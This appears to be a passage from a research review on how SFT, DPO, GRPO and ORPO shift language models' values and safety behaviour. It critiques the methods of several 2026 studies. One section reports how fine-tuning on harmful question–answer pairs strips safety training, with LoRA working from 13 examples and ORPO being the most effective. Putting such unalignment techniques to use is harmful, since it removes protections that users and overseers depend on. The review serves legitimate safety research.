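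After SFT alone, starting from instruction-tuned models instead of pretrained ones changed agreement scores by only 0.02 on average and 0.07 at most. The differences were larger for training sequences that included DPO or GRPO, especially when most of the data were Republican. This is surprising because those sequences all began with SFT, which should have removed most of the starting model's influence. The first SFT stage may have changed the model's top answers but left other effects of its earlier training, which later stages then made visible.

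### Values that the training did not target

Training a model to express one value can change others. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, using 15 traits, including honesty, creativity, privacy and deception. They took pairs of answers from four public preference datasets and used a language model to list the values in each answer. For each trait, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and marked that answer as preferred. They trained eight models with 8 to 13 billion parameters on each set, using DPO. They also tested a system prompt that told the model to express the trait.

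The trained and prompted models often expressed related values too, such as innovation along with creativity, and fairness along with justice. Some of this is probably just overlap between the labels, since an answer that discusses justice will usually mention fairness.

The changes in safety are harder to attribute to labelling. On 500 harmful requests, models refused more often on average after training for empathy, honesty or legality, and less often after training for deception or violence. Training for creativity reduced refusals more than training for deception or violence did. This may be because, in many pairs where only one answer was creative, the other was a refusal. Retraining without the pairs that contain a refusal would test this.

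In tests of human-like language, models trained for any of the 15 traits became more empathetic and validating. But Arora and colleagues measured these changes, and the changes in refusals, by comparing trained models that also had the system prompt with untrained models that didn't.

The prompt could be responsible for much of the effect. For OLMo-2-Instruct, the target trait appeared in 2.7% of answers before any intervention, 3.9% after training, 53.8% with the prompt alone and 56.4% with both. For the pretrained version, the prompt alone had no effect, training raised the figure from 1.9% to 5.4%, and the combination raised it to 18.7%. A comparison of trained and untrained models under the same prompt would be needed to find the effect of training on refusals.

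The study does provide useful evidence about DPO's beta, because the prompt was the same at every setting. Lowering beta from 0.9 to 0.01 made 13 of the 15 target traits more common. Creativity, for instance, rose from 9.5% to 51.4% of answers. The DPO objective implies this direction, but Bhatia and colleagues reported the opposite in their own beta sweep.

The amount of data didn't predict the size of the effect. At the standard beta of 0.1, the models expressed justice in 50% of answers after training on 3,590 pairs, but curiosity in only 14% after training on 15,758. The test prompts were about political issues, where justice is an easier trait to express. The labels also varied in quality. Human raters found the target trait in 97% of the answers they checked for deception but in only 38% for empathy.

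Arora and colleagues trained only with DPO, so their results can't show whether DPO spreads changes to other values more than SFT would. Chen and Shen (2026) compared the two directly in *Value Alignment Tax*. They built 29,568 test items, each of which describes a social situation and an action that supports or violates one of 56 values. A model rates the action from 1 to 5, and the researchers combine the ratings into scores for ten broad values, such as security, power and hedonism, then compare the scores before and after training.

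Chen and Shen trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to give less weight to power, using SFT and DPO separately with the same learning rate and LoRA settings. They write that DPO matched or exceeded SFT's gain on this target, but with larger side effects. In their table, DPO's gain reached 0.125 over six checkpoints, while SFT's never exceeded 0.029 and was below zero at four of them. The two methods never made similar progress on the target, so one can't tell which has larger side effects for the same gain.

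The measure of side effects has problems as well. Chen and Shen calculate how strongly the changes in each pair of values correlate across situations, and collect the correlations in a table $R$. For ten values, their overall score is

$$\text{nVAT}=\frac{\lVert R\rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each value correlates perfectly with itself, so the ten diagonal entries alone give a score of 1. The published scores range from 0.099 to 0.128 for SFT and from 0.122 to 0.158 for DPO, so they must come from a different calculation.

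If the scores represent the typical size of a correlation, chance could produce most of them. The number of items implies 264 situations, of which about 80 were in the test set. With 80 situations, unrelated changes would show correlations of about 0.11. The results of prompting the models also fit this explanation, because those scores stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 whether the gain on the target was 0.02 or 0.83. Scoring the same model twice, with no training in between, would show how much of the measure is noise.

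Liu and colleagues looked for side effects on three tests of social bias. Scores on two of them changed little with the opinion mixture. Scores varied more on the third, which measures how much a person's age, gender or race affects the model's decisions. When the prompts stated these characteristics explicitly, SFT generally produced the largest changes and sequences ending in GRPO produced smaller ones. SFT's higher learning rate is again a possible reason.

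Training on a narrow task can have broad effects too. In the Olmo experiments described earlier, training on buggy code lowered some safety-related values. To test whether such effects depend on the algorithm, an experimenter could train the same starting model to write equally buggy code, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. If its answers on unrelated subjects changed by similar amounts in both cases, the broad effects would more likely come from what the model learned to do than from the loss. As a control, training the model to write harmless code of the same kind with each algorithm would show how much those answers change without the bugs.

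### Removing and restoring safety training

Several algorithms can either remove a model's safety training or restore it. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried both on instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To remove safety training, they used 390 harmful questions, each with a compliant answer and a safe one, usually a refusal. They then asked the models 1,900 other harmful questions and counted the unsafe answers.

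The study compares four SFT methods (LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3) with two preference methods (DPO and ORPO). The SFT methods share one objective and differ in how they add or adjust parameters. ORPO combines an SFT loss on the preferred answer with a term that lowers the odds of the rejected one, and uses no reference model.

ORPO was the most effective at removing safety training, and the only method that worked on Gemma 2. LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA had a moderate effect and IA3 almost none. Zhang and colleagues place DPO with the moderately effective methods in their main comparison, but describe it as largely ineffective at every dataset size in another experiment.

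The ranking also depends on the amount of data. LoRA made three of the four models much less safe with only 13 examples. ORPO needed more examples but eventually had a larger effect.

To restore safety, Zhang and colleagues trained altered versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on public safety data. DPO was generally the most effective method, except on models altered with LoRA or QLoRA, but it reduced Llama's performance on ordinary tasks. Most attempts to remove Gemma's safety training had failed, but further safety training with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO then made the model less safe.

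These outcomes can't isolate the effect of the loss, because all the methods trained on the same questions and preferred answers, but DPO and ORPO also used the rejected answers. When the aim was to remove safety training, those two methods could train the model to avoid refusals as well as to imitate harmful answers. LoRA and IA3 also produced different results despite sharing both the loss and the data, so a difference between methods may not come from the loss.

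Likelihood displacement might explain why DPO was better at restoring safety than at removing it. DPO can make a rejected answer less likely without making the preferred one more likely. If the rejected answer is harmful, almost anything the model writes instead will count as safe, even if it is useless, whereas training the model away from refusals only counts as a success if it then writes something harmful. Likelihood displacement would also fit the drop in Llama's ordinary performance. Counting how many of the safe answers were coherent refusals would help test the idea.

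The data had a clearer effect on the kind of harm. When Zhang and colleagues divided the test questions into ten categories, models that had lost their safety training showed similar patterns across categories, whichever method had removed it. After they restored safety, the pattern depended mainly on which safety dataset they used. The method mostly affected how unsafe the model became overall. Part of the similarity could be a ceiling effect, since models that answer nearly every harmful question can't differ much between categories.

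### The models and subjects tested so far

The two controlled studies of expressed values trained open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters and mostly asked them about political subjects. Liu and colleagues also compared groups by education and religion, but used questions from the same surveys of American opinion. It is unclear whether the results would be similar for honesty, loyalty or attitudes to risk, or for political questions in other countries.

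Larger comparisons have not varied both data and algorithm in the same way. Bhalla and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but used DPO for the preference stage in every model. Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini models covers all the later stages at once.

The formulas for where SFT, DPO and GRPO should settle on a two-answer question don't include model size, so their predictions could hold for larger models. Size could matter more on questions outside the training data, where a model's answers depend on how it relates new questions to those it has seen. With a limited budget, an experimenter could therefore train a large model on a few data mixtures with two algorithms, then test it mostly on questions outside the training data, with the answer options in random order.
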